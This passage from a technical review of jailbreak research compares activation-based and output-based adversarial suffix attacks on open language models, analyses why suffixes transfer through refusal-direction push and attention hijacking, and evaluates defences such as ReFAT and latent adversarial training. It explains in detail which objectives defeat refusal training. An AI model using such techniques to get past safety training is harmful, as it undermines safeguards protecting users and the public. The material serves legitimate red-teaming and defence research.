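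The table seems to mix different numbers of attempts on Gemma. The 0.53 for nanoGCG matches the ten-attempt rate in an appendix, which gives a single-attempt rate of 0.20, but it lacks the mark that SSR's multi-attempt results carry. Using the single-attempt rate would increase the lead of SSR's steering version from 1 percentage point to 34. It is also unclear how many attempts the Qwen baseline of 0.85 reflects, since it lies between the appendix's single-attempt rate of 0.81 and its ten-attempt rate of 0.89.

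It is also unclear what counts as one attempt for SSR, because one run can produce many usable suffixes, like the 160 candidates from the 16-second run on Llama 3.2 1B. That run is one attempt if a judge checks only the suffix with the lowest loss, but closer to 160 if the judge checks them all and one success is enough.

Other differences could favour either side:

- **System prompt.** The nanoGCG runs used either no system prompt or the software library's default. For SSR, Winninger and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant" on every model that accepts a system prompt. Arditi and colleagues' results for Llama 2 show that such a difference can matter a great deal.
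- **Suffix length.** The nanoGCG suffixes had 25 to 35 tokens, while SSR sometimes needed only three. A longer suffix can do more, but the search has more combinations to consider.
- **Tuning.** SSR's users have to choose layers, the weight of each layer and several other settings. Winninger and colleagues adjusted nanoGCG's settings for each model too, but it has no layers to choose.

The search algorithms are fairly similar, because nanoGCG can also swap several tokens at once and return to earlier candidates. But the attacks differ in so many other ways that the table can't show how much of SSR's advantage comes from its objective. The rates may also be too high, given what Akar found on re-judging SSR's outputs. The table does suggest that a tuned activation-based attack can work on Llama 3.2 models that this version of GCG almost never jailbreaks.

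### Changing only the objective

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, the 2024 paper on the acceptance direction, tests this more directly. It reports results in five settings for GCG with its usual objective and with one based on internal representations.

| GCG, usual objective | GCG, representation-based objective | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 26.2% | 62.3% | +36.2 |
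| 41.0% | 69.4% | +28.5 |
| 57.1% | 73.9% | +16.7 |
| 62.3% | 80.8% | +18.5 |
| 99.6% | 98.9% | −0.8 |

The new objective helped most where GCG had been least successful. This is partly unavoidable, because an attack that already succeeds 99.6% of the time can barely improve. But SSR's results are similar, with a small lead over nanoGCG on Qwen and large leads on the Llama models.

The same objective did little to help AutoDAN, which rewords a handwritten template. It raised the success rate by 7 points in one setting, lowered it by 14 in another and changed it by 2 points or less in the other three. The loss fell smoothly during the search with GCG but fluctuated with AutoDAN. According to the paper, AutoDAN succeeds mainly through random variation, so the objective matters less.

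In Akar's comparison, ActGCG and GCG differ in little besides the loss. Both attacks started from the same suffix and ran for the same number of steps on the same 22 requests, and HarmBench's classifier judged the answers. The last column shows results for ActGCG with twice as many steps.

| Model | GCG, 250 steps | ActGCG, 250 steps | ActGCG, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.6% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
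| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | 40.9% | 54.5% |

At 250 steps, ActGCG succeeded on three more requests than GCG on Gemma and two fewer on Qwen. Across both models, ActGCG succeeded 15 times out of 44 and GCG 14, a difference too small to be evidence that either objective is better overall. With 500 steps, ActGCG passed GCG's score on Qwen, but Akar didn't run GCG for the extra steps, which might have helped it too.

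The choice of judge doesn't explain why ActGCG beat GCG on Gemma but not on Qwen, because phrase matching gave the same ordering (90.9% against 36.4% on Gemma, and 90.9% against 100% on Qwen). GCG's performance varied more between the two models than ActGCG's did. GCG was also much weaker on Gemma than on Qwen in Akar's German experiments and in SSR's appendix, so part of ActGCG's lead on Gemma may come from GCG doing badly on that model.

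Akar tried four steering strengths for ActGCG's target, which may have given ActGCG an advantage in tuning. But Akar chose 1.0 because direct steering was more effective at that strength, even though the suffixes worked slightly better at 0.5 across the two models combined.

Among activation-based objectives, small design choices made as much difference as switching from outputs to activations. On the same 22 requests to Gemma, SSR's cosine objective succeeded once when it used only the last token and five times when it used all the template markers. Output-based GCG succeeded three times and ActGCG six, so in this experiment SSR's objective beat GCG only when it used all the markers.

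Cakar and colleagues also kept GCG's search and the number of steps fixed when they tested Activation-Guided GCG on Llama 2 7B. They conclude from the phrase-matching scores that activation-based objectives have much better "sample efficiency", meaning they achieve more in the same number of steps. The HarmBench scores give this little support, since they were 4% or lower for every suffix. The searches also stopped after 200 steps, and Cakar and colleagues cite an 88% success rate for GCG on this model when it has enough steps. An activation-based objective could therefore be ahead after 200 steps only because it makes progress sooner, and GCG might eventually catch up.

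### Reversing the score in Mechanistic AutoDAN

Collu and colleagues compared their attack, Mechanistic AutoDAN, with ordinary AutoDAN under matched conditions, a control that the suffix experiments lack. Mechanistic AutoDAN rewords a whole jailbreak template instead of searching for a suffix, and differs from ordinary AutoDAN in scoring each variant with a probe. Both are genetic searches, which make each round's variants from the best-scoring variants of the previous round. Both attacks had the same number of variants per round, maximum number of rounds, judge and 100 requests.

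On the two small models, the probes did about as well as the output-based score. AutoDAN succeeded on every request to Llama 3.2 3B, and the probe versions succeeded on 92 to 100%, depending on the layer and type of probe. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, AutoDAN reached 87% and the probe versions 82 to 96%. Without any search, the template succeeded on 34% of requests to Llama and 4% to Qwen, so the search clearly helped a lot.

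If the probe had been guiding this search, reversing its score to favour refusals should have made the attack much less successful. Collu and colleagues tried this with ten probes, six on Llama and four on Qwen. Success fell with four probes, rose with four and stayed the same with two. The average success rate was 92.7% with the normal score and 93.1% with the reversed one.

So on these models, selecting variants in which the probe detects less refusal doesn't explain the attack's success. If many rewordings of the template work, a search that tests several each round will soon find one, however it ranks them. The output-based score may matter just as little here, but Collu and colleagues didn't report a reversed version of ordinary AutoDAN.

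Reversing the objective would be a useful control for suffix searches too. If an attack succeeds as often with the objective reversed, its success comes from something else, such as the number of suffixes it tries.

### Less time per round on a larger model

On Qwen 3.6 27B, the template alone never worked, so success depended more on the search. The table compares AutoDAN with four of the six probe versions. Search time covers making and scoring the variants, while total time covers the whole attack on one request.

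| Score | Success rate | Search time per round | Average rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, output-based | 0.89 | 17.4 s | 19.6 | 868 s |
| Linear probe, layer 1 | 0.32 | 1.5 s | 42.0 | 1,176 s |
| Linear probe, layer 10 | 0.82 | 4.8 s | 23.3 | 754 s |
| Small neural network, layer 10 | 0.79 | 4.3 s | 24.4 | 770 s |
| Linear probe, layer 32 | 0.73 | 8.2 s | 28.6 | 1,000 s |

The layer 10 probes succeeded somewhat less often than AutoDAN, but scoring took far less time. Collu and colleagues report that the probes cut the time per round by 60 to 72%. The 60% figure is probably an error, because it relies on a search time of 7.05 seconds for the neural network probe at layer 10, which is identical to the time listed for a different probe at layer 29. An appendix lists 4.33 seconds instead, which is close to the time for the linear probe at layer 10 and would make the reduction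 about 75%.

The total time fell much less, from 868 seconds to 754 with the linear probe, or 13%. Dividing total time by the number of rounds gives an average of about 44 seconds per round for AutoDAN, of which the search took 17. The other 27 seconds presumably went mostly on writing and judging full answers, which a probe doesn't speed up. With the linear probe at layer 10, a round took about 32 seconds, but the attack needed more rounds. Total times also varied so much between requests that Collu and colleagues don't consider the difference statistically significant.

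Time per round can be misleading. The layer 1 probe was the quickest to compute, but it guided the search so little that the attack took longer than AutoDAN and usually failed. On the small models, the probes again made each round's search quicker, but on Llama every probe version took longer in total than AutoDAN, on average.

Collu and colleagues didn't report the reversal control for the 27-billion-parameter model. The gap between layers 1 and 10 partly substitutes for it, because the same search did much better with a more informative score. The probe therefore appears to have guided the search on this model, although the output-based score still gave the highest success rate.

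### Where the speed comes from

Using activations can make an attack faster because each forward pass can stop at the last layer the attack reads, or because the objective can lead to a working suffix in fewer steps. An attack that uses activations can also be faster because it has a more efficient optimiser, which has nothing to do with activations.

SSR's reported times combine all three. For Llama 3.2 1B, an appendix lists 0.3 minutes per jailbreak for the probe version and 5,610 minutes for nanoGCG, a ratio of almost 19,000. The nanoGCG figure is probably in seconds, because another table in the appendix gives 94 minutes (5,640 seconds) per attempt, and the times for Qwen and Gemma match in the same way. With this correction, SSR was about 310 times as fast as nanoGCG per attempt on Llama 3.2 1B and 14 times as fast on Gemma 2 2B (4 minutes versus 54).

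These times exclude probe training, which took 15 minutes on average and is needed only once per model. Even with training included, SSR would have been faster for a single request to Gemma, at about 19 minutes in total.

Stopping early can explain only a small part of the difference. Running a third of the model cuts the compute for each pass by a factor of about three, or four in the earlier example, where the attack also didn't have to process the tokens of the target opening. On Llama 3.2 1B, SSR's most successful combination of layers included layer 14 of 16, so stopping there would save only about an eighth of the compute. The rest of the 310-fold difference must have other causes, such as fewer steps, fewer candidates per step or shorter suffixes. A better objective could have let SSR use fewer steps, but the reported times don't isolate its effect.

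Soft-GCG, the second method of Cakar and colleagues, shows how much a change of optimiser can do without using activations. Its objectives are output-based, and one of them is the same as GCG's. But it searches using a continuous relaxation, which treats each position in the suffix as a mixture of tokens and gradually adjusts the proportions.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A position that holds 70% of the first and 30% of the second gives the model the vector (0.7, 0.3), which isn't a real token. The optimiser can follow the gradient to change these proportions gradually, in all positions at once. Meanwhile, the method lowers a setting called the temperature, which makes the larger share dominate. The mixture might become 99% and 1%, and at the end the method keeps only the first token.

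Lowering the temperature in this way is meant to avoid the problem Akar had with soft suffixes, which stopped working once each vector was replaced by the nearest real token. It appears to have helped. Cakar and colleagues had expected to need some ordinary GCG steps at the end to repair the damage from choosing real tokens, but with the total number of steps fixed, using Soft-GCG throughout worked better.

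On Llama 2 7B, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes and GCG took 81 on the same hardware, which Cakar and colleagues report as a 33-fold speed-up. In shorter runs, the speed-up was about 43-fold. The operation counts from *Claudini* suggest why. A forward pass counts as one unit and a backward pass as two. A Soft-GCG step uses one of each, or three units. A GCG step uses the same three units for its gradient, plus one forward pass per candidate. With the 128 candidates used in the shorter runs, that makes 131 units, about 44 times as many. The close match with the measured speed-up may be partly luck, since real running times also depend on the hardware and on how long the model takes to load.

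Soft-GCG also had a higher success rate than GCG in this comparison, but success was measured by phrase matching, and the long runs had only one suffix per configuration.

Cakar and colleagues then ran Soft-GCG on four Gemma 3 models. The success rate, measured by phrase matching, fell as the models got larger, from 58% with 1 billion parameters to 34% with 4 billion and zero with 12 billion. Because phrase matching usually overstates success, the zero is good evidence that this attack failed on the largest model. Their abstract states that larger models resist "both activation- and suffix-based attacks", and they suggest this may be because larger models represent refusal in a more distributed way.

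However, their activation-based experiments used only Llama 2 7B, so the failure on Gemma 3 12B isn't direct evidence about activation-based objectives. Stronger safety training, the output-based objective or the optimiser could have caused it. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, about twice the size of Llama 3's, also makes the relaxed search harder, because each position needs a weight for every token. Model size alone doesn't rule out guidance from activations, since Mechanistic AutoDAN succeeded on up to 82% of requests to a 27-billion-parameter model, although it started from a handwritten jailbreak template and could reword all of it.

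## Why do some suffixes work on other requests and models?

Most of the success rates so far come from tests on the same model, and often the same request, that the search used to optimise the suffix. A suffix transfers across requests if it also gets that model to answer a different request, and across models if it works on a model that the search didn't use. The same weights still process the suffix when only the request changes, but two different models share only the text.

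### Three quantities that predict transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*) ran GCG on four open models to find out what distinguishes suffixes that transfer. For each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, they generated 100 suffixes with different random seeds, or 10,000 per model. They analysed how each suffix did on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. A language model judged the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

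Some requests gave way to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on their own request but succeeded on others. To explain these patterns, the group measured three quantities at a single layer. If r is the refusal direction, h₀ the activation of a request alone and h its activation with a suffix, they are

refusal connectivity = h₀·r

suffix push = h₀·r − h·r

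orthogonal shift = length of the part of h − h₀ at right angles to r

For example, let r = (1, 0) and suppose a suffix moves a request from (4, 3) to (1, 7). The request's refusal connectivity is 4, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with each quantity. It allows for some requests being easier, and some suffixes stronger, for reasons that the three quantities don't capture. The table gives the coefficients with each quantity as the only predictor and with all three together. An asterisk marks coefficients that are not statistically significant.

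| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Refusal connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

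Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when the quantity rises by one standard deviation. On Llama 3.2, suffix push has a coefficient of 1.28, so a rise of that size multiplies the odds by about 3.6 and would raise a 1% chance of success to 3.5%. On Llama 2, the coefficient is 3.56, which multiplies the odds by about 35 and would raise a 1% chance to 26%. Suffix push is the only quantity with a large effect in the same direction on every model.

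Refusal connectivity on its own predicts transfer only for Vicuna. One reason may be that it has a single value per request, which gives the regression only 100 values. Another may be that a request's starting point matters most when the push is held fixed. For example, a push of 5 moves a request from 4 to −1, but moves one that starts at 7 only to 2, which is still on the harmful side. When the regression includes all three quantities, higher connectivity is associated with less transfer, and the association is significant on three of the four models.

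The orthogonal shift shows the opposite pattern. On Llama 2, its coefficient falls from 2.54 to −0.28 once the other quantities are included. Suffixes that push hard against refusal probably also move the activation a long way in other directions, so when the shift is considered alone, its coefficient reflects the effect of the push. The remaining coefficient is small and changes sign between models.

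Similarity in subject matter between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other. Ball and colleagues compared the request that produced a suffix with the request they tried it on, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). This similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in transfer on any model. The regression with all three quantities explained 69% on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

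The group tested transfer across models by trying suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen and the reverse. The Llama suffixes transferred better. They describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one, but Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak, so suffixes from almost any model might do better on it. Push and connectivity again predicted which Llama suffixes worked on Qwen. In the other direction, there were too few successes to detect any relationship with a regression.

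### Correlation and cause

These results are correlational. A suffix might succeed because it moves the activation, or because some other property of the suffix both moves the activation and gets the model to answer. Ball and colleagues ran two small experiments to look for a causal effect.

In the first, they had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and found that rephrasings with lower refusal connectivity were only slightly easier to jailbreak. The correlations were −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so connectivity accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation. Some rephrasings also presented the request as hypothetical, which could make a model more likely to answer for reasons other than connectivity.

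In the second experiment, they added a term to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 that rewarded suffix push. Over 20 requests, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% with the best of six weights, and fell to about 1% with the two heaviest. A term that rewarded orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at best, and the heaviest weights reduced it to almost zero. Reporting the best of six settings exaggerates such gains somewhat. The experiment is consistent with push having a modest causal effect.

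The other suffixes in the study came from ordinary GCG, which does not use the refusal direction, so their pushes were a by-product of making an affirmative opening more likely. For any one request, h₀·r is constant, so minimising the signed projection h·r maximises the push. The regression therefore gives reason to expect activation-based objectives to transfer well, if a suffix's push on one request carries over to others.

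### How a suffix crowds out the request

The three quantities describe where a suffix moves an activation but not how. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced the effect to attention. They collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. They define a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it works. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

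A suffix can influence the answer only through attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and, at every layer, blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later positions at a time. The jailbreaks consistently failed when the template markers before the answer could not attend to the suffix. Blocking attention from other positions, such as the opening words of the answer, caused failure only occasionally.

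The suffix does more at the markers than produce an agreeable first word such as "Sure". When the researchers wrote an affirmative opening into the answer themselves and blocked the flow again, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They took 300 pairs of attempts at the same request, one successful and one failed, and copied the attention output at the markers from the successful attempt into the failed one. The model now answered in most cases, even though the failed suffix was still in the prompt. The attention output at a few positions is therefore usually enough for a jailbreak, which also supports using these positions in activation-based objectives.

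To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes there, Ben-Tov and colleagues define a dominance score. Let u be the total update that attention adds at the last marker in one layer, and s the part of it that comes from the suffix. Then

dominance of the suffix = (s·u) / (u·u)

The scores of all parts of the prompt sum to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), and the scores are 12/16 = 0.75 for the suffix and 4/16 = 0.25 for the request. Unlike SSR's hijack score, which uses only attention weights, this score also depends on the size and direction of the vectors that attention collects.

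In one example, the request's contribution to the last marker began to fade after layer 7, and a GCG suffix dominated from about layer 15. A row of exclamation marks in place of the suffix did not have this effect. Across 30 requests, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text of similar length, including handwritten instructions to comply.

More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance. The rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 over 350 suffixes at layer 20 of Gemma, and 0.62 over 100 suffixes at layer 21 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The relationship persisted when the researchers measured dominance only in attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of success. The correlations are moderate, though, and the suffixes are not fully independent. The 1,200 suffixes come from only 300 searches, because they include versions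 from intermediate steps as well as the final ones, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,200 independent suffixes would.

### How crowding out relates to the refusal direction

A suffix that crowds out the request would push the activation away from refusal even if it added nothing along the refusal direction itself. Suppose that, without a suffix, attention to the request adds (3, 0) to the activation at the last marker, where the first entry is the component along the refusal direction. If a suffix draws away two-thirds of that attention, the request adds only (1, 0), so the push is 2. If the suffix also adds (−2, 1), the push grows to 4. Suffix push measures only the total, while the dominance score measures how much of the update came from each part of the prompt.

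This account also matches what Arditi and colleagues saw with their single suffix, where alignment with the refusal direction fell as attention moved from the request to the suffix. The suffix crowds out the request at the markers, but each token of the answer can still attend to the request directly, which is presumably why the answer stays on topic.

We don't know how much of the push comes from lost attention to the request and how much comes from what the suffix itself adds. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution but left open how it relates to known directions and how the MLPs process it. Ball and colleagues measured the push but not its sources. Measuring both the suffix's contribution and the push for the same suffixes would show whether dominance still predicts transfer after accounting for the push.

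### Do internal objectives transfer better?

Cakar and colleagues had expected suffixes optimised against the refusal direction to generalise better than output-based ones. The best-controlled evidence that an internal objective improves generalisation comes from work on attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the markers to the suffix and kept the rest of the search the same. Average universality rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B it rose from 35% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. The new objective still included the affirmative opening, so the gain came from combining internal and output-based scores.

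Winninger and colleagues report "extremely poor transfer rates" for SSR, which leaves the model's output out of its objective, and attribute them to the attack being surgical. The flattening of the probe loss may also contribute, because a suffix that moves one request just far enough will fail on another that starts further on the harmful side.

Akar tested transfer more systematically with ActGCG, optimising one suffix for about 20 requests at once, then trying it on new requests and on other models from the same family. Akar evaluated the refusal results with HarmBench's classifier.

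| Source model | Behaviour | Training requests | New requests | Similar or smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | German | 90% | 73% | 65% | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | German | 95% | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | German | 95% | 97% | 95% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal | 45% | 32% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Refusal | 45% | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refusal | 36% | 36% | 5% | not tested |

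Both kinds of suffix worked on new requests. The refusal suffixes did about as well on 22 new requests as on the ones they were optimised for. The drop on Gemma and the rise on Qwen were only three requests each. In a separate test, Akar trained suffixes on four categories of harm and tried them on four others. They worked on 30 to 50% of requests in the new categories and on 30 to 60% of new requests in the original four. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that similarity between requests matters little.

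The German suffixes usually transferred to other models, but the refusal suffixes mostly didn't. Without a suffix, Akar's four main models reached rates of 5 to 14%, and all but one of the refusal transfer rates are within or below that range. The exception is 32% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Akar gives no rate without a suffix for that model, but it answered 12% of unmodified harmful requests in Winninger and colleagues' experiments, so the suffix probably had some effect.

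Akar didn't test how well ordinary GCG suffixes transfer in the same setting. The ActGCG results therefore show that an activation-based suffix can generalise across requests, but not that it generalises better than an output-based one.

Collu and colleagues did make that comparison for Mechanistic AutoDAN. They took the prompts each search had produced on one model and tried them on the other two. The table shows the results for linear probes.

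| Source model | Score used in the search | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Template without search | 34% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Output-based | – | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe, layer 1 | – | 42% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe, layer 10 | – | 17% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe, layer 14 | – | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen 4B | Output-based | 61% | – | 15% |
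| Qwen 4B | Probe, layer 1 | 48% | – | 10% |
| Qwen 4B | Probe, layer 10 | 81% | – | 36% |
| Qwen 4B | Probe, layer 17 | 55% | – | 20% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Output-based | 66% | 27% | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Probe, layer 1 | 32% | 5% | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Probe, layer 10 | 74% | 50% | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Probe, layer 32 | 59% | 29% | – |

Prompts optimised against the layer 10 probe transferred better than those optimised against the output-based score, with either Qwen model as the source. Three of the four gaps are 20 points or more, which is unlikely to be chance with 100 requests. Collu and colleagues suggest that refusal features in early or intermediate layers may be less specific to one model, while later layers are more involved in how each model writes its answer.

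The Llama results don't fit this pattern. The layer 1 probe transferred best there, and layer 10 did worse than the output-based score. The poor transfer from layer 1 of the 27-billion-parameter model also has a simpler explanation, which is that the search seldom succeeded even on its own model. The 32% it achieved on Llama is about what the template achieves without any search.

The choice of probe may not account for all of the differences either. On the two smaller models, reversing the probe's score barely changed success on the source model. Collu and colleagues report no transfer results for the reversed score, so rewording, rather than the probe, may account for some of the transfer.

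### Why a model-specific direction might limit transfer

A refusal direction is a list of numbers that has meaning only inside the model that produced it. Collu and colleagues note that a probe trained on one model can't be used on another, because differences in architecture, training data and random starting weights can change how activations are arranged. An activation-based search looks for any text that lowers the score in the source model, and its objective doesn't favour text that would have the same effect in other models.

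Suppose a suffix changes the activation by (−5, 0) in the source model and by (−1, 4) in a second model, and each model's refusal direction is (1, 0). The suffix pushes the activation 5 units against the refusal direction in the first model but only 1 unit in the second, where most of the change is perpendicular to that direction. The first model's weights and refusal direction stay the same when the request changes, so the suffix is more likely to produce a similar push on another request to that model. This would explain why ActGCG's refusal suffixes generalised across requests but not across models.

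An output-based objective also relies on one model's weights, but its target is text that other models can produce too. This doesn't guarantee transfer. In Ball and colleagues' experiments, GCG suffixes optimised on Qwen almost never worked on Llama 3.2.

In Akar's German results, the suffixes mostly transferred to other models, even though the German vector was as specific to its source model as the refusal vector. The difference is probably that many models understand the same written requests for German. A search that starts from one model's activations may therefore find German-related tokens that mean much the same to other models. There may be no equally plain way to ask a model to stop refusing.

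Another of Akar's experiments supports this explanation. Halfway through some searches, a larger language model rewrote the suffix as readable text, and the search then continued. For German, the transfer rate from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B was 100% with this step and 5% without it, though the test prompts differed. But for refusal, rewritten suffixes worked on at most 10% of requests to any other model.

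## Can models be trained to withstand these attacks?

If jailbreaks tend to work by suppressing a model's refusal direction, its developer can suppress that direction during training and teach the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called ReFAT based on this idea.

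### How ReFAT works

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks to teach it to resist them. Training against suffixes takes a lot of compute because the developer has to keep running a search such as GCG as the model changes. Yu and colleagues wanted to imitate an attack with less compute. They collected successful prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, handwritten templates and PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. All four attacks shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along the refusal direction to its average for the unmodified harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

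This doesn't prove that the attacks work only through the refusal direction. Adding that direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoring it might also block a jailbreak that worked in some other way. But it was a good reason to try removing the direction as a stand-in for an attack. ReFAT has four steps:

1. Every few training steps, recompute the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, because training keeps changing them.
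2. About half the time, subtract this difference from the activations of harmful requests, in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests whether or not the subtraction took place.
4. Train it on harmless requests too, with unaltered activations, so that it keeps answering them.

In the earlier toy model, the difference between the averages was (3, 0). Subtracting it moves a harmful request from (4, 3) to (1, 3). The first entry now looks harmless, so the model can learn to refuse only by using other information, such as the second entry. The activations are altered only during training.

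Yu and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 examples from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows attack success rates on 400 requests before and after training, averaged over three automated judges. The last row shows how many other XSTest prompts the models answered.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
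|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
| Handwritten templates | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |
| Direct removal of the refusal feature | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 97.2% → 97.6% | 92.4% → 88.4% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

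The subtraction seems to have been essential against GCG. When the researchers trained the three models on the same data without it, GCG still succeeded on 28.3%, 57.5% and 54.7% of requests. Training with the subtraction changed each model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

Two other forms of adversarial training defended Llama against GCG better than ReFAT did, with attack success rates of 11.8% and 9.1%. ReFAT's clearest advantages were that it resisted direct removal of the refusal direction and used little compute. It needed an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, compared with 2,566 and 6 for R2D2, a method that trains against GCG suffixes. Yu and colleagues say ReFAT needs about 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, which matches the ratio of forward passes alone. If forward and backward passes are counted equally,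 the ratio is about 1,000.

The attacks ran at their default settings, and none of the text-based ones scored activations. Some GCG suffixes still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama by getting it to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the training didn't prepare the model for these cases because the instructions they used to compute the refusal feature were too similar to one another in language and style.

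### Later tests of ReFAT

These experiments used models that are now old. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because the method has no official implementation and they couldn't reliably reproduce its reported performance.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, did retrain it, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested it against four attacks that edit a model's weights to remove refusal, and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the answer and the model continues from there. They combined the results into a single score:

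score = (1 − harm) × (worst of three behaviour measures) × (share of knowledge-test accuracy retained)

The behaviour measures are coherence, directness (whether the model answers the question) and the share of harmless prompts the model doesn't refuse. The score uses the worst of the three, so a defence can't score well by breaking the model. If a model produces no harmful answers but refuses 86% of harmless prompts, its score can't exceed 0.14.

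Five of the eight models scored lower with ReFAT than with no defence. On Qwen 2.5 7B, ReFAT training raised the average harm score under prefilling from 0.10 to 0.53. Needless refusals fell slightly, from 5.1% to 3.9%, so they don't explain the lower score.

The attacks were partly adapted to the defence, since the weight edits estimated a new direction for each defended model and used the most effective layer. They included no suffixes, so a poor result does not contradict the gains against GCG in 2024. The retrained version may also lack something that made the original effective. Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and ran the others at their published default settings. When they searched for better settings on Qwen 2.5 7B, the score of another defence, representation rerouting, rose from 0.46 to 0.76.

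### Latent adversarial training

ReFAT always simulates an attack by removing the same kind of feature. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the small change to the activations that does most to produce a harmful answer, then trains the model to resist it. LAT covers more possible attacks but takes more compute. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it used 11 forward and 11 backward passes per step.

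LAT did well against output-based attacks in Coalson and Hong's experiments. They tested five models and reran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against every defended version, so those attacks were adapted to each defence. Three other attacks used fixed templates or rewrote requests without using the target model. The table gives averages over the five models, and its last column rates the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

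| Defence | GCG success | Success, six attacks | XSTest prompts answered | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 28.4% | 92% | 6.6 |
| Extra refusal training | 17.3% | 11.1% | 59% | 4.9 |
| Adversarial training on input vectors | 6.0% | 4.5% | 46% | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 6.3% | 3.3% | 60% | 5.8 |
| LAT | 2.0% | 2.1% | 61% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.7% | 1.6% | 80% | 6.3 |

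LAT cut GCG's success rate from 44% to 2%, but the models refused many more harmless prompts. The share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 72% to 10% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 94% to 86% on Qwen 2.5 14B. Brugere and colleagues found the same problem on Llama 3.2 1B, where LAT lowered the harm score to 0.003 but raised the over-refusal rate to 86%.

DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), is closer to ReFAT. It removes the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training and also teaches the model to recover after a harmful opening. Removing the direction too rarely leaves the model vulnerable, while removing it too often makes the model refuse too many harmless requests. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) describes another variant that uses a mask to remove refusal features from selected entries of the activation.

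LAT looked weaker when Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 2 7B by directional ablation in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. The LAT model resisted a direction taken from the original model better than one computed from its own activations. After ablation of its own direction, it refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for a model trained with changes to its input vectors. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so LAT may have made no difference to this attack.

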